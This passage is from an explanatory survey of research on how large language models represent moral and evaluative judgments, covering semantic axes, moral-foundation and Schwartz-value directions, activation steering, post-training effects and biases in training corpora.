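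The models could nevertheless distinguish between kinds of goodness. For 81-92% of the pairs, when a phrase was followed by "is a matter of", the models gave the highest probability among five standards to the one people had chosen. Random guessing would match people's choice 20% of the time. Liga and colleagues also wrote 23 sets of matched examples that differed only in who would suffer, such as driving off without fastening your child's seatbelt or your own. A classifier using the models' activations identified the moral case in 90% of the sets. Other researchers have looked for a separate direction for each moral concern, such as harm or fairness.

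This information played only a small part in the verdicts. In seven of the eight models the team tested, removing the direction associated with moral words weakened the preference for the better act by 2-11%. A direction from non-moral to moral subject matter couldn't replace the general one either. Adding it made the models more likely to call something a moral matter but lowered their ratings of everything. Someone who wants to measure moral disapproval may need to read both directions, because the general one could give a lost raffle a bad score and the one for moral subject matter wouldn't distinguish theft from charity.

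## Does the geometry of large language models match human judgments?

In the 1950s, Charles Osgood developed the semantic differential, a questionnaire on which people rate a concept on a series of scales between opposites, such as rough and smooth. Psychologists found that a general sense of good and bad dominates how people rate words on such scales. Two recent studies compare people's answers to a questionnaire of this kind with the vectors inside large language models.

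### Osgood's three dimensions

Heise (2010), in *Surveying Cultures*, traces the idea to research on how people match music to moods and colours, often with surprising agreement. Osgood then noticed that scales with different names could produce nearly the same answers. When people rated social concepts, their ratings on fair-unfair, kind-cruel, honest-dishonest and valuable-worthless all correlated with one another at 0.90 or more. A few basic dimensions might therefore account for ratings on any number of scales.

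To test this, Osgood's team paid 100 undergraduates to rate 20 concepts on 76 scales taken from *Roget's Thesaurus*. They analysed the ratings with factor analysis, a relative of principal component analysis, and found three main dimensions: evaluation (good or bad), potency (strong or weak) and activity (active or passive). Across their studies, evaluation usually accounted for half to three-quarters of the variation the analysis explained. Potency accounted for about half as much, and activity for about as much as potency or slightly less. The dimensions are useful because a concept can score high on one and low on another. For example, people rated both "hero" and "pacifist" as good, but "hero" as strong and "pacifist" as weak.

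Osgood's team started again in 21 communities around the world to test critics' suspicion that the three dimensions were a peculiarity of English that translation had carried into other languages. In each community, the team asked teenage boys for adjectives in their own language and built the scales from those. They found the same three dimensions in a wide variety of cultures.

The linguist Uriel Weinreich made a different objection, which Osgood largely accepted. Weinreich argued that the scales measure the feelings a word evokes, not what it means. If people rate "surgery" as cruel, they are probably reporting a feeling about knives and blood.

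### One survey, two kinds of vector

Both studies of language models use a survey by Andrei Boutyline and Ethan Johnston, who recruited 1,750 people online in proportions that roughly matched the US population. The survey used the same 360 words and 20 scales as a 1950s study of college students, and added scales for social qualities, such as free-unfree and equal-unequal. Each person rated only some of the word-scale combinations, and each word received an average of 24 ratings per scale. That is enough for a fairly dependable average, since Heise found that reliability rises steeply when researchers combine several people's ratings.

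Kozlowski, Dai and Boutyline (2025), in *Semantic Structure in Large Language Model Embeddings*, compared the survey with the input embeddings of Gemma 3, a family of open models from Google. Input embeddings are the vectors the model looks up before any layer processes the context, so a word has the same one in every sentence. This makes them the closest thing in a large model to word2vec. The team built each semantic axis from ten pairs of opposites and scored words by their cosine similarity with the axis.

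The researchers left out 59 words that Gemma splits into pieces. They also left out twelve scales. Some nearly duplicated other scales, some, such as deserving-undeserving, had too few usable opposites, and others, such as liberal-conservative, had ratings that varied too much to give a reliable average. These exclusions are reasonable when testing a method, but they leave little evidence about the scales on which people disagree most.

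In *Semantic Structure of Feature Space in Large Language Models*, Kozlowski and Boutyline (2026) moved from the input embeddings to the middle layers, where researchers usually look for directions to read or steer. They used two of Meta's Llama models, with 3 billion and 70 billion parameters. They put each word into four prompts, such as "What do you think of when you hear the word…?", and averaged the activations.

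| | Gemma 3 input embeddings | Llama 3 middle-layer activations |
|---|---|---|
| Words | 301 | 360 |
| Scales | 28 | 32 |
| Correlation with people's ratings, by scale | 0.3 to 0.7 | above 0.3 to above 0.8 |
| Variation in word scores that three components explain | 40-55% | over 70% |

All the scales correlated positively with people's ratings, and Qwen models gave similar results. The higher figures for activations suggest that the middle layers hold more of what people associate with a word, but the two studies also used different models, words and scales. The smaller Llama model matched people's ratings slightly better than the larger one did.

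### Which dimensions carry over?

The studies also tested whether scales relate to each other in the same way in models as in people. For each pair of scales, they compared the correlation between people's survey ratings with the cosine similarity between the model's axes. The first is high if, for example, people tend to rate kind things as beautiful, and the second is high if the two axes point in similar directions. Across pairs, the two measures had a correlation of 0.76 for the 12-billion-parameter Gemma model.

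Kozlowski and colleagues then looked for the main components in the survey and in Gemma. In both, the first component was clearly evaluation. In the survey, it ran from "fraud" and "thief" to "graceful" and "peace". In Gemma, the scale most closely tied to the first component was good-bad.

The second component differed between the survey and Gemma. In the survey, it ran from "lazy" and "soft" to "sword" and "army", and the team identified it as potency. That label takes some interpretation, because the scales most closely tied to the component were passive-active and slow-fast. In Gemma, it ran from "plain" and "slow" to "spicy" and "fiery", and the team called it "vibrancy". The third component was roughly activity in both.

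The Llama models showed a similar mismatch. Their first component corresponded closely to the survey's, but the second and third did not line up well. Kozlowski and Boutyline argue that the three components together still cover much the same space, just as two maps of a town can show the same streets with different directions at the top. Canonical correlation analysis adjusts for this difference by searching for the combinations of components that agree best. After this step, all three dimensions matched well, though some of that agreement comes from the search itself, which would find a partial match even between unrelated sets of numbers. Someone reading a single model can safely conclude that its first component is evaluation, but needs to check the second against people's ratings before calling it "power".

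Other work also finds that models match human ratings most closely on evaluation. *Valence-Arousal Subspace in LLMs* (2026) compared a model's word representations with human ratings of 44,728 English words. The correlation was 0.71 for valence (how pleasant a word is) but only 0.23 for arousal (how exciting or calming it is). According to the paper, the correlation for arousal is lower because arousal depends on the situation, which an isolated word doesn't supply.

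In *Replicating the Geometry of Emotion Representations in a Base Open-Weights Model*, Hollowell (2026) used 205,200 short stories, each written by Claude Sonnet 4.5 about one of 171 emotions. Hollowell ran them through a base model, Gemma 2 27B, and computed a vector for each emotion. The first component of those vectors correlated at 0.72 with people's ratings of valence, the good-bad dimension. Sofroniew and colleagues had found 0.81 in Claude Sonnet 4.5 with the same method. The second component correlated at 0.67 with arousal, but only in later layers and when the analysis included all 171 emotions, so Hollowell doesn't count it as replicated. In the input embeddings, the correlations were 0.48 for valence and 0.18 for arousal, which fits the idea that arousal depends on context. Since Gemma 2 27B had no post-training, a model can learn valence from text prediction alone.

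Models may also capture evaluation best because people agree about it most. Heise reports that 1970s ratings by Black and white Americans correlated at 0.65 for evaluation, 0.38 for potency and 0.03 for activity. White Americans and Germans agreed more, but the three dimensions ranked in the same order. If writers disagree about which things are strong or active, their text gives a model a less consistent pattern to learn.

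### Making winter beautiful

If the axes overlap, moving a word along one should also move it along the others. To test this, Kozlowski and colleagues asked Gemma whether it associated "winter" more with "kind" or "cruel", and recorded the probability of each answer. Then they steered the vector for "winter" towards "beautiful" and asked again. The model became more likely to answer "kind", although they had not steered the word along the kind-cruel axis. They repeated this for every word and pair of scales.

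The geometry explains why this happens. Let w be the word's vector, f the beautiful-ugly axis and g the kind-cruel axis, with f and g both of length 1. Moving the word a distance δ along f changes its position on g as follows:

(w + δf)·g = w·g + δ(f·g)

Here f·g is the cosine similarity of the two axes. If f·g is 0.3 and the word moves 0.35 towards "beautiful", the word also moves 0.105 towards "kind". If the axes are at right angles, the word doesn't move along the "kind" axis.

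The change in position follows from arithmetic, so the experiment tested whether the model's answers would also change. They did, roughly in proportion to the cosine similarity between the axes. In the smallest Gemma model, steering along one axis changed the answers on the most closely aligned axes by an average of about 10 percentage points. The effects in the larger models were smaller but still substantial.

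Kozlowski and Boutyline found the same pattern in the middle layers of Llama. They steered the model by changing activations only where the rated word appeared in the prompt, not at the position from which the model produces its answer. The steering therefore had to work by changing how the model represented the word, rather than by pushing the answer "kind" directly into the output.

The spillover was much weaker in the 70-billion-parameter model, but steering also had only about a tenth of the effect on the scale it was aimed at as it had in the smaller model. Kozlowski and Boutyline conclude that the larger model is mostly harder to steer in general, so the weaker spillover is not clear evidence that larger models keep the scales further apart. The larger model's axes still seem to overlap somewhat less. Three components accounted for over 45% of the variation among the axes in the small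 model and over 33% in the large one. They would account for about 9% if the axes were at right angles to each other.

### Removing the overlap

To steer one property without changing others, engineers can first try to remove the overlap between them. One method is whitening, which rescales the space so that words vary equally in every direction and no two coordinates are correlated. It multiplies each vector by Σ^(-1/2), where Σ is the covariance matrix, a table of how much each coordinate varies and how much each pair varies together.

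Suppose words have two uncorrelated coordinates and vary three times as much in the first as in the second. The kind-cruel axis is (3, 1) and the beautiful-ugly axis is (3, −1). Their cosine similarity is (9 − 1)/10 = 0.8, because both depend mainly on the first coordinate, which might represent general goodness. Whitening divides the first coordinate by 3, so the axes become (1, 1) and (1, −1), and their cosine similarity falls to zero.

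In Gemma, whitening lowered the average correlation with people's ratings by about 20%, equivalent to a drop from 0.50 to 0.40. Kozlowski and colleagues had predicted this. People judge how kind something is partly by how good it seems overall, so an axis with that general component removed matches their ratings less well.

This is a plausible explanation, but besides removing overlap, whitening magnifies directions in which words hardly differ, and these may contain mostly noise. Magnified noise would lower the correlations even if the overlap meant nothing. The match between the model's axes and the survey's correlations is better evidence, because noise wouldn't reproduce a pattern found in people.

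### What does a kindness score measure?

The overlap makes it hard to know what a score on one axis measures. If "good", "kind", "safe" and "beautiful" point in similar directions, a score on any one of them also partly measures the others.

The correlations with the survey can't rule out an extreme version of this problem. Suppose a model's kind-cruel axis contained information only about general goodness, and correlated at 0.7 with people's good-bad ratings. If those ratings correlated at 0.8 with people's kind-cruel ratings, we would expect the axis to correlate with the kind-cruel ratings at about 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.56, which is well within the range that the Gemma study reported. This would look like convergent validity for kindness, even though the axis had no discriminant validity against goodness.

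Kozlowski and Boutyline think instead that models use the overlap to store how the properties relate to each other. A space with thousands of dimensions has room for a vast number of directions that are almost at right angles, so a model could keep kindness and beauty apart if that helped it predict text. Overlap would help a model generalise: if something is kind, it is probably safe too, and a model with overlapping axes makes that guess automatically. On this view, a kindness axis with the other properties removed would no longer represent what people mean by kindness. They add that if many properties relevant to safety share a few dimensions, developers may find them easier to audit and control.

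The overlap is probably learned and not an accident of limited space, but a learned overlap can still differ from people's judgments. Several of the open models that Cho and colleagues tested linked morality to grammar much more closely than people did, with correlations of 0.33 to 0.46 between the two ratings. The number of parameters made no difference, so lack of room doesn't seem to be the cause. In the model they checked, the correlation was still 0.40 among sentences matched for predictability, so the cause wasn't that immoral and ungrammatical sentences are both unusual. Removing overlap by reversing the moral direction also brought the model's price estimates closer to the real prices, which is the opposite of the effect of whitening in Gemma.

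The two sets of results are compatible because the researchers asked people for different things. People asked whether winter is kind or cruel have little to rely on except their feeling about winter, which easily affects their ratings on every scale. People judging grammar or price have a standard, which they can apply even to a sentence about a terrible act. Models closely resemble people when people report associations, but some resemble them less when people set their associations aside to make a judgment. Many judgments about values require people to do this, such as judging whether a pleasant colleague treated someone unfairly.

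Some of the overlap in the survey may also come from how people fill in questionnaires. Heise found that when asked how strong or active something is, some respondents in effect report how good it is. If some of Boutyline and Johnston's respondents did this, a model that agreed with the survey would be matching this way of answering as well as the respondents' actual views of what they rated.

A researcher can test whether a model's kindness axis holds more than general goodness by removing goodness from both the model's axis and the survey ratings. In the model, they subtract from the kindness axis k its projection on the good-bad axis g, which leaves k − (k·g)g when g has length 1. In the survey, they keep the part of each kindness rating that the goodness rating doesn't predict. "Medicine", for instance, might turn out to be less kind than its goodness suggests, and "puppy" kinder. If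 words' positions on the remaining axis agree with what remains of their ratings, the axis holds information about kindness in particular. If they don't, the axes for kindness, safety and beauty may be copies of one good-bad scale, and agreement between them would not be independent evidence.

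## Do large models represent distinct human values, and where do these features come from?

A model's representations of different moral concerns could all be copies of one good-bad scale, just as its axes for kindness, safety and beauty could be. Psychologists similarly disagree about whether people's objections to cruelty, cheating, disloyalty and blasphemy come from several separate concerns or from a single concern about harm. Researchers have recently looked for separate directions inside language models, mostly using two lists of values that psychologists drew up for people.

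### Two lists of values

Moral Foundations Theory deals with what people condemn. Kirgis (2025), in *Differences in the Moral Foundations of Large Language Models*, traces it to a 2009 paper by Jesse Graham, Jonathan Haidt and Brian Nosek, who wanted to explain moral disagreement between liberals and conservatives. They proposed five foundations, and researchers later added liberty as a sixth. To measure them, Scott Clifford and colleagues wrote short vignettes in 2015, each describing a violation of one foundation:

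| Foundation | Example of a violation |
|---|---|
| Care | A boy on the subway chuckles at an amputee |
| Fairness | A student copies a classmate's answers in a final exam |
| Loyalty | An employee jokes with competitors about his company's bad year |
| Authority | A girl takes the car after curfew, against her father's orders |
| Sanctity | A man has sex with a frozen chicken before cooking it |
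| Liberty | A man tells his fiancée that she must switch to his political party |

The theory also predicts that the five values fall into two groups. Care and fairness protect individuals, while loyalty, authority and sanctity bind people into communities. In the original surveys, liberals gave more weight to the first group, and conservatives weighted all five more equally.

The main rival is the theory of dyadic morality, which holds that people judge an act wrong to the extent that they see it as harming someone. On this account, people who condemn the man with the chicken sense a victim, even if they can't name one. The evidence from people falls between the two theories. Surveys often find several dimensions, but they are correlated. Brain scans show overlapping but distinguishable activity for different moral concerns.

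Shalom Schwartz's theory of basic values lists ten values that people pursue: power, achievement, hedonism, stimulation, self-direction, universalism, benevolence, tradition, conformity and security. A later version has 19. Schwartz arranged the values in a circle. *Beyond Independent Labels* (2026) explains that neighbouring values have compatible goals, while opposite values conflict. For example, benevolence is next to universalism and roughly opposite achievement. The theory is useful for testing models because it predicts which directions should be similar as well as how many there should be.

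### Five foundations in fourteen models

Yu, Yi and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models*, looked for the five original foundations in seven open base models and the assistants made from them, with 7 to 70 billion parameters. The team had GPT-5 mini expand Clifford's set of vignettes to more than 200 per foundation. They also used vignettes in which someone merely breaks a social norm, for example by refusing to replace an old rotary phone.

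They ran the vignettes through each model and recorded the activation h at the last token. The direction for a foundation is the difference between two averages, scaled to length 1:

v = (average of h over A − average of h over B) ÷ length of that difference

For the main results, A contains the vignettes for one foundation and B contains the social-norm vignettes. If the care vignettes averaged (5, 1) and the social-norm vignettes averaged (2, 5), the difference would be (3, −4). Dividing it by its length, 5, would give the care direction, (0.6, −0.8).

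The team tested these directions on Reddit posts that people had labelled by foundation, keeping only posts with a single, confident label. They scored each post as v·h, then measured how far the scores of, say, care posts were from those of a non-moral baseline. They used the Wasserstein distance, which is the average distance the scores in one group would have to move to make the two distributions match, and divided it by the spread within the groups. When both distributions have the same shape, the result is the gap between their averages in standard deviations.

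In all 35 combinations of base model and foundation, the posts were separable in the expected direction, with distances from 0.16 to 0.71. The AUC was above 0.55 in every case. This is the probability that a randomly chosen post about the foundation scores higher than a randomly chosen baseline post, and guessing would give 0.5. Authority had the highest median AUC across the base models, at 0.611, and loyalty had the lowest, at 0.562.

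These are mostly weak separations. Two bell curves of equal width that are 0.71 standard deviations apart still share about 72% of their area, and at 0.16 they share about 94%. Such scores can't reliably sort individual posts. But the test was demanding, because directions built from one-sentence vignettes had to work on real posts by people who weren't writing about moral psychology.

### How much did the design decide?

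Some of the separation comes from how the team chose layers. For each model and foundation, they considered only layers where the scores came out in the expected order, then reported the one where the posts were furthest apart. In base Llama-3.1-8B, the order was wrong in 33% of layers on average. Because they chose the best of 32 layers using the same posts they measured, the result is exaggerated by an unknown amount. Choosing the layer on half of the posts and measuring the separation on the other half would avoid this.

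The vignettes may also differ in ways unrelated to the foundations. To check GPT-5 mini's work, the team had 39 people, mainly PhD students, rate how wrong the acts were. The new vignettes averaged 3.31 out of 5, close to the originals' 3.45. But the instructions for vignettes about emotional harm told GPT-5 mini to use strangers and to avoid family, close friends and people in authority. This kept the care vignettes from turning into stories about authority or loyalty. As a result, parents and bosses should be rare in that part of the care set and common in the authority set, so a direction could partly track who is in the story.

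A more basic limitation is that the team fixed the five categories in advance. A difference between averages always gives a direction, whatever the categories are. Vignettes about football, tennis and chess would probably also give three separable directions, but that wouldn't show that sport has three psychological foundations.

The team used sparse autoencoders, which were available for four of the models, to find features related to each foundation's direction. At every fourth layer, they picked the ten features most similar to that direction. GPT-5.1 described each feature from the web texts that activated it most, and five people with expertise in the theory checked the descriptions, correcting about 8% of them. In the Llama assistant, one care feature responded to graphic accounts of suffering, including an article on a disease that kills rabbits.

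Other matches are looser. The authority features include one for job titles such as "assistant professor" and one for organisational management. A fairness feature responds to the quality of evidence in medical studies. These features concern institutions and standards, but not obviously moral questions such as whether a daughter should obey her father. For loyalty, the team found no feature that GPT-5.1 could label with high confidence, which they attribute to the limited sample of texts.

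### What the steering showed

The team also steered the models during a questionnaire about the foundations. They used seven strengths, from -20% to 20% of a layer's usual activation size, and fitted a straight line to the change in the ratings. A combination of model and foundation passed if the slope was positive and the line explained at least 90% of the variation, and 68 of the 70 combinations did.

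This is good evidence that the directions affect answers, but it is weaker than it sounds, because a case passed if any one layer met the criteria, and the criteria concern how straight the line is, not how steep. For base Llama-3.1-8B, the reported slope was 0.41, so the strongest push, 0.2, changed a rating by about 0.41 × 0.2 = 0.08 points on a five-point scale. For the Mistral assistant, the slope was 2.62, so the same push changed a rating by about half a point.

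Yu and colleagues report how steering along each foundation changed answers about that foundation. To show that the care direction is specific to care, they would also need to show that steering along it doesn't change answers about loyalty. It might, because steering along one axis in Gemma and Llama also changed answers on others.

They did test one direction, from authority to care, on other questionnaires. Pushing a model towards care should raise its scores for universalism and benevolence and lower them for tradition and conformity. Across six such outcomes and 14 models, 76% of the changes had the predicted sign, compared with the 50% that guessing would give. Two of the six outcomes were composites that overlapped with the others, so they add little evidence. Answers to a question about political views moved in the predicted direction in only 4 of the 14 models.

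### One morality or several?

Yu and colleagues interpret the separate directions as support for the view that morality has several foundations, but their comparisons between foundations fit the theory's list less well. Loyalty and authority were nearly indistinguishable in all 14 models, with distances of 0.06 to 0.27. Fairness was closer to authority than to care in 12 models, although the theory groups it with care. Sanctity was separate from all the other foundations in 12 models. The result looks more like three groups (care, sanctity, and a cluster of fairness, loyalty and authority) than five foundations.

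*How Language Models Organize and Structure Moral Knowledge* (Reblitz-Richardson, 2026) found some of the same structure with a different design. The study trained a probe for each of the six foundations in small base models, pairing each moral sentence with a neutral one of similar length, grammar and topic. The six directions had an average cosine similarity of 0.26, an angle of about 75 degrees, compared with 0.013 for six non-moral properties, including tense and sentiment. The foundations were therefore distinct but had something in common.

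Using one shared set of neutral sentences can create the appearance of a common core. When Reblitz-Richardson compared six non-moral properties with a shared set, their average similarity rose to 0.53, twice the figure for the moral foundations. Separate neutral twins avoid this problem, but they don't show that the common component is moral. It could be emotional charge, because sentences about betrayal and cruelty are more emotional than their neutral twins. Reblitz-Richardson acknowledges this possibility but didn't test it.

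The directions didn't form the theory's two groups either, though this was a weak test. There are only ten ways to divide six foundations into two groups of three, so the predicted division had a one-in-ten chance of ranking first by luck. It never ranked higher than fourth. Care and sanctity clustered together in 10 of 16 layers, whereas Yu and colleagues found sanctity far from care in most of their models. Given this disagreement, it would be premature to draw conclusions about the structure of morality from either study.

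Separate directions are also weak evidence against the harm theory, because its supporters can agree that people and models easily distinguish theft from blasphemy. Their claim is about why people judge both to be wrong. A more relevant experiment would remove a model's representation of harm and test whether the model still rated what the man did with the chicken as wrong. If it didn't, that rating would depend on the representation of harm, at least in that model.

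The experiments by Liga and colleagues suggest a third possibility. Their models could tell moral matters from other kinds, but relied mostly on a general distinction between better and worse when giving a verdict. A model could therefore represent loyalty, sanctity and care separately while judging violations of all three on one scale, which needn't be about harm. These experiments don't show whether people judge this way, and Yu and colleagues caution that the distances between their foundations aren't a direct test of the theory as an account of human morality.

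### Finding Schwartz's values

A direction meant to represent a value can easily track the topic of the training texts instead. In *Internal Value Alignment in Large Language Models through Controlled Value Vector Activation*, Jin, Li and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o write texts that did or didn't express each of Schwartz's ten values. When they simply asked for examples of "security", the positive texts were full of words like "digital" and "financial", which hardly appeared in the negative ones. Of the 25 most frequent words in the positive texts, 22 weren't among the top 25 in the negative texts. A probe trained on these texts could therefore tell them apart by detecting a topic such as online banking, without representing security as a value.

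The team then had GPT-4o rewrite each positive text so that the characters acted on the opposite value, while changing the setting and sentence structure as little as possible. This cut the number of unmatched words from 22 to 8, and most of the remaining words, such as "safe" and "peace", were about security itself. For each value, they trained a probe on the matched texts and used the probe's weights as the direction for that value.

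One test of what a direction represents is which words it makes the model more likely to produce. For achievement, these included "perseverance" and "persistence", and for hedonism, "indulge" and "gourmet". The lists also contained fragments of computer code and unrelated names, so the directions were recognisable but noisy.

Their steering method, ConVA, uses the probe to decide how hard to push. If the probe gives an activation h the probability σ(w·h + b) of expressing a value, and the target probability is P, the smallest sufficient push along v is

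ε = (σ⁻¹(P) − w·h − b) ÷ (w·v)

Suppose w·h + b is −1, w has length 2, and the target probability P is 0.88, so σ⁻¹(P) is about 2. The push is then (2 + 1) ÷ 2 = 1.5. The method leaves activations that already meet the target unchanged. Because it pushes the others until the probe's output reaches the target, that output can't also be evidence that the method worked, and the team had GPT-4o judge the resulting answers instead.

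Even a well-matched direction might only detect talk about a value. In *BACH-V*, Zhang, Kang and colleagues (2026) tested this with ten values they chose, including patriotism, equality, curiosity and rest. In six open models, they trained probes on abstract discussions of each value, then applied the probes to stories. One story, which never mentions curiosity, describes children who find a hidden diary in an attic and spend hours deciphering it. A curiosity probe that has learned more than the word should respond to this story. In all six models, the probes responded more to stories about the value they were trained on than to stories about the other values. They also responded to reasoning about decisions that involved that value.

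Steering along these directions changed how the models judged stories and which actions they chose, but not how they judged abstract discussions. Zhang and colleagues suggest that abstract values may act as stable anchors. They also consider a simpler explanation. The models were already nearly certain whether an abstract passage concerned a value, so steering had little room to change their answers. The team had removed the clear-cut cases from the tests on stories and decisions.

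The probes' scores for the stories agreed with ratings from GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5. But GPT-4o supplied the probes' training labels, so this comparison would not reveal an error that all four models share.

### Values a model expresses without being told to

A researcher can collect examples of a value by telling a model to express it or by waiting for the model to do so unprompted. Han, Lim and colleagues (2026), in *Dual Mechanisms of Value Expression*, tested whether the two methods give the same direction in a model's activations. They had assistant models answer 26,334 questions that people had put to chatbots, once with no special instructions and once with a profile such as "You value Stimulation". GPT-4o-mini sorted the answers by whether they expressed the value. For each method, the direction was the average activation for answers that expressed the value minus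 the average for those that didn't.

For every value, the unprompted and prompted directions were similar but not identical. The team removed the overlap by subtracting from each direction its projection on the other. They then steered Qwen2.5-7B with the full directions and with the remainders. The table shows the average change in the model's scores for the ten values in English.

| Direction added | Questionnaire (6-point scale) | Free-text answers (scored 0 to 10) |
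|---|---|---|
| Unprompted | +1.86 | +1.03 |
| Prompted | +2.44 | +1.12 |
| Unprompted, overlap removed | +0.23 | +0.57 |
| Prompted, overlap removed | +1.31 | +0.52 |

With the overlap removed, the prompted direction kept over half its effect on the questionnaire, while the unprompted one lost almost all of its effect. This seems to be because the extra part of the prompted direction isn't specific to any one value. The difference between the two directions was similar for all ten values, with an average cosine similarity of 0.476. Adding the average difference also made models follow instructions better in translation tasks. In free-text answers, where there is no rating scale to comply with, what remained of the prompted direction had no advantage.

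A direction built from a model that was told to value tradition partly measures instruction-following. To measure what a model has learned about tradition, it is safer to use a direction built from unprompted answers, or the overlap between the prompted and unprompted directions.

The overlap also reproduced some of Schwartz's circle. When the team plotted the ten shared directions on two principal components, which explained 72.5% of the variation among them, compatible values tended to be near each other. The match was good for Schwartz's four broad groups of values and weaker, though better than chance, for the ten individual values. The parts that differed between prompted and unprompted directions showed no circle. *Steering Geometry* (2026) reports a similar pattern, with high cosine similarity between compatible values and low or negative similarity between conflicting ones.

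The circular arrangement is more impressive than finding ten separable directions, because the theory could have been wrong about the arrangement. But the way the answers were labeled may have partly produced the circle. An answer that recommends helping refugees could count as both benevolence and universalism, and directions built from many of the same answers will be similar whatever the model represents. Having people assign each answer to only one value would show how much of the circle remains without this overlap.

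### What post-training changes

Han and colleagues call unprompted values "intrinsic", but their main results come from assistants, so those values could come from the pretraining text or from post-training. Base models help separate the two. Reblitz-Richardson followed a model with about 1.5 billion parameters through its early training. Probes for the six foundations were no better than guessing at the start, with 51% accuracy, but reached 73% after 1,000 steps and 97% after 5,000. By then the probes' directions had also become similar to each other, with an average cosine similarity of 0.34, which later fell slightly. Nobody had trained the model to be an assistant, so it must have learned these distinctions from predicting text.

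Post-training then changes the representations in ways that depend on the developer. Yu and colleagues compared each assistant with its base model at the layer where the base model separated the posts best. The distance for care rose by 0.35 in Llama-3.1-8B, and the distance for sanctity rose by 0.25 in Mistral-7B. In Qwen2.5-7B, all five foundations became less separable, with distances falling by 0.09 to 0.34. The largest Llama model hardly changed.

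The comparison slightly disadvantages the assistants because it uses the layer that suited the base model. If post-training only moves a representation to another layer, that representation will look weaker. This could account for some of the fall in Qwen, though the best layers in its assistants also tended to show lower or similar separation. It can't explain the increases in Llama and Mistral.

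The distance only measures how well posts can be told apart, so a weaker care direction doesn't mean that an assistant cares less. In *Value Drifts*, Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025) studied how post-training changes the positions a model takes in its answers. They trained the same base models on two popular sets of example answers and asked them 550 questions about topics such as abortion and immigration. The first set consists of real conversations with GPT-3.5, which often avoided taking sides. On immigration, it raised the share of neutral answers from a small Llama model by 38 percentage points, mostly within the first tenth of training. The second set, synthetic tasks meant to teach a model to follow instructions, left that share almost unchanged and raised support for immigration by 15 points.

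The next stage of post-training, in which a model learns from pairs of better and worse answers, usually changed these positions little. In the standard datasets, the preferred and rejected answers expressed much the same values, so the model could learn little about values from them.

Post-training can also exaggerate the opinions in its data. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?*, used survey questions on which two groups, such as Democrats and Republicans, mostly gave different answers. They varied the proportion p of training examples that followed the first group, then measured the model's agreement with it:

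agreement = n₁ ÷ (n₁ + n₂)

Here n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of questions on which the model gave the first or second group's majority answer. If 70% of the examples were Democratic and the model then gave the Democratic answer to 90 questions and the Republican answer to 10, its agreement would be 0.9, and training would have amplified the imbalance by 0.2. All five training sequences tested amplified the imbalance on reworded versions of the training questions. The amplification was much smaller when the model reasoned before answering. On questions the training hadn't covered, the model shifted in the same direction but by less.

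These preferences could be hard to remove. A second round of training on balanced example answers restored balance, but training on balanced pairs of answers barely changed the models' preferences. The preferences also passed to smaller models trained on the first model's output, even when that output contained no explicit opinion questions. Two assistants that agree about a value may therefore have learned it from the same model, in which case their agreement would be poor evidence about the people who wrote the original text.

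A reading from an assistant reflects both what people wrote and what its developers chose to train on, including choices they may not have thought of as being about values. Base models are better for studying what people wrote. Comparing a model's base and assistant versions shows roughly how much of a reading came from post-training, but the developers of the strongest current models don't release the base versions.

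### Larger models and the American public

Kirgis found that more capable models differed more from humans in their judgments. The experiment covered 21 models from six companies, ranging from GPT-3.5 to Gemini 2.5 Pro. The models rated 116 of Clifford's vignettes from 0 (not at all wrong) to 4 (extremely wrong), and Kirgis compared their ratings with those of a nationally representative sample of Americans.

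The models ranked the kinds of violation in roughly the same order of severity as people did. But on average they rated violations of care, fairness and liberty as more severe than people did, and violations of loyalty, authority and sanctity as less severe. The gap was largest for loyalty. Almost every company's larger and newer models were further from the American average than its smaller and older ones.

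The human ratings were about ten years old and came from a single survey, so part of the gap could reflect changes in public opinion. Kirgis also couldn't determine which stage of training was responsible. Models from the same company tended to give similar ratings, which suggests that post-training was responsible. Kirgis tentatively attributes the loyalty gap to the fact that loyalty often conflicts with honesty, which companies deliberately train for. For example, the employee who jokes about his company's bad year is disloyal, but he may be telling the truth. Yu and colleagues found that loyalty was also the hardest foundation to separate in base models, so some of the gap may come from the pretraining text.

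Kirgis asked the models how wrong each act was, not how wrong Americans would say it was, so these results don't show that larger models know less about what Americans think.

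## Whose values does the training text record?

The American public is a convenient comparison for models trained mostly on English, but their training text isn't a representative sample of American opinion, or of anyone else's. An opinion enters the training text only if someone writes it down, the writing survives in a usable form, and a developer keeps it. Each step favours some people and opinions over others.

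### From a town's opinions to its texts

Suppose 6,000 of the 10,000 adults in a town think gambling is acceptable and 4,000 think it is wrong. The table uses invented numbers to show how each group is represented in a corpus.

| Who is left | Accept gambling | Condemn gambling | Share accepting |
|---|---|---|---|
| All adults | 6,000 | 4,000 | 60% |
| Those who write | 600 | 800 | 43% |
| Those whose writing reaches a library or website | 200 | 400 | 33% |
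| Those who give a view on gambling | 50 | 200 | 20% |
| The same people, after 20 who accept gambling write that it is wrong | 30 | 220 | 12% |
| Those whose writing passes the developer's filter | 20 | 220 | 8% |

No single step favours the opponents by more than two to one, but together the steps reduce a 60% majority to 8% of the corpus. In a real corpus, some steps would probably favour opposite sides and partly cancel out.

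A corpus can be lopsided because some people are more likely than others to write and be published. *A Language Model from 1913* (Luo, Shinnick and colleagues, 2026) describes TypewriterLM, a model trained only on English text from 1700 to 1913. Books from Harvard Library's collections make up 97.7% of that text. In *Chronologic*, Underwood, Qiu and colleagues (2026) built a test of how well models can write like people in particular settings between 1831 and 1930. They caution that published writing disproportionately reflects the experience of elites, so their test can't show whether a model resembles a random person on the street in 1850. They began with a random selection of library books, then had to search for missing perspectives, including books by women and the autobiography of a formerly enslaved man.

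According to *Time Machine Experiments* (2026), archives and digitisation can compound the biases of the written record. Poor scanning is one way this can happen. In *Introducing talkie*, Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026) describe Talkie-1930, a model they trained on English text from before 1931. They found that, for the same amount of computing, training on conventional machine transcriptions gave 30% of the performance of training on human transcriptions. Simple cleaning raised this to 70%. The transcription software struggles with complicated layouts, so a model may learn less from a crowded newspaper page than from a cleanly printed novel.

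People also rarely write down what everyone around them takes for granted, a problem known as reporting bias. Suppose 99,000 people in a population of 100,000 believe guests shouldn't steal from their hosts, and 10,000 believe eating meat is wrong. If one in a thousand of the first group and one in twenty of the second write a statement of their belief, the corpus will contain 99 statements against stealing and 500 against eating meat. Reporting bias may also have pushed everyday words towards the European end of the race axes.

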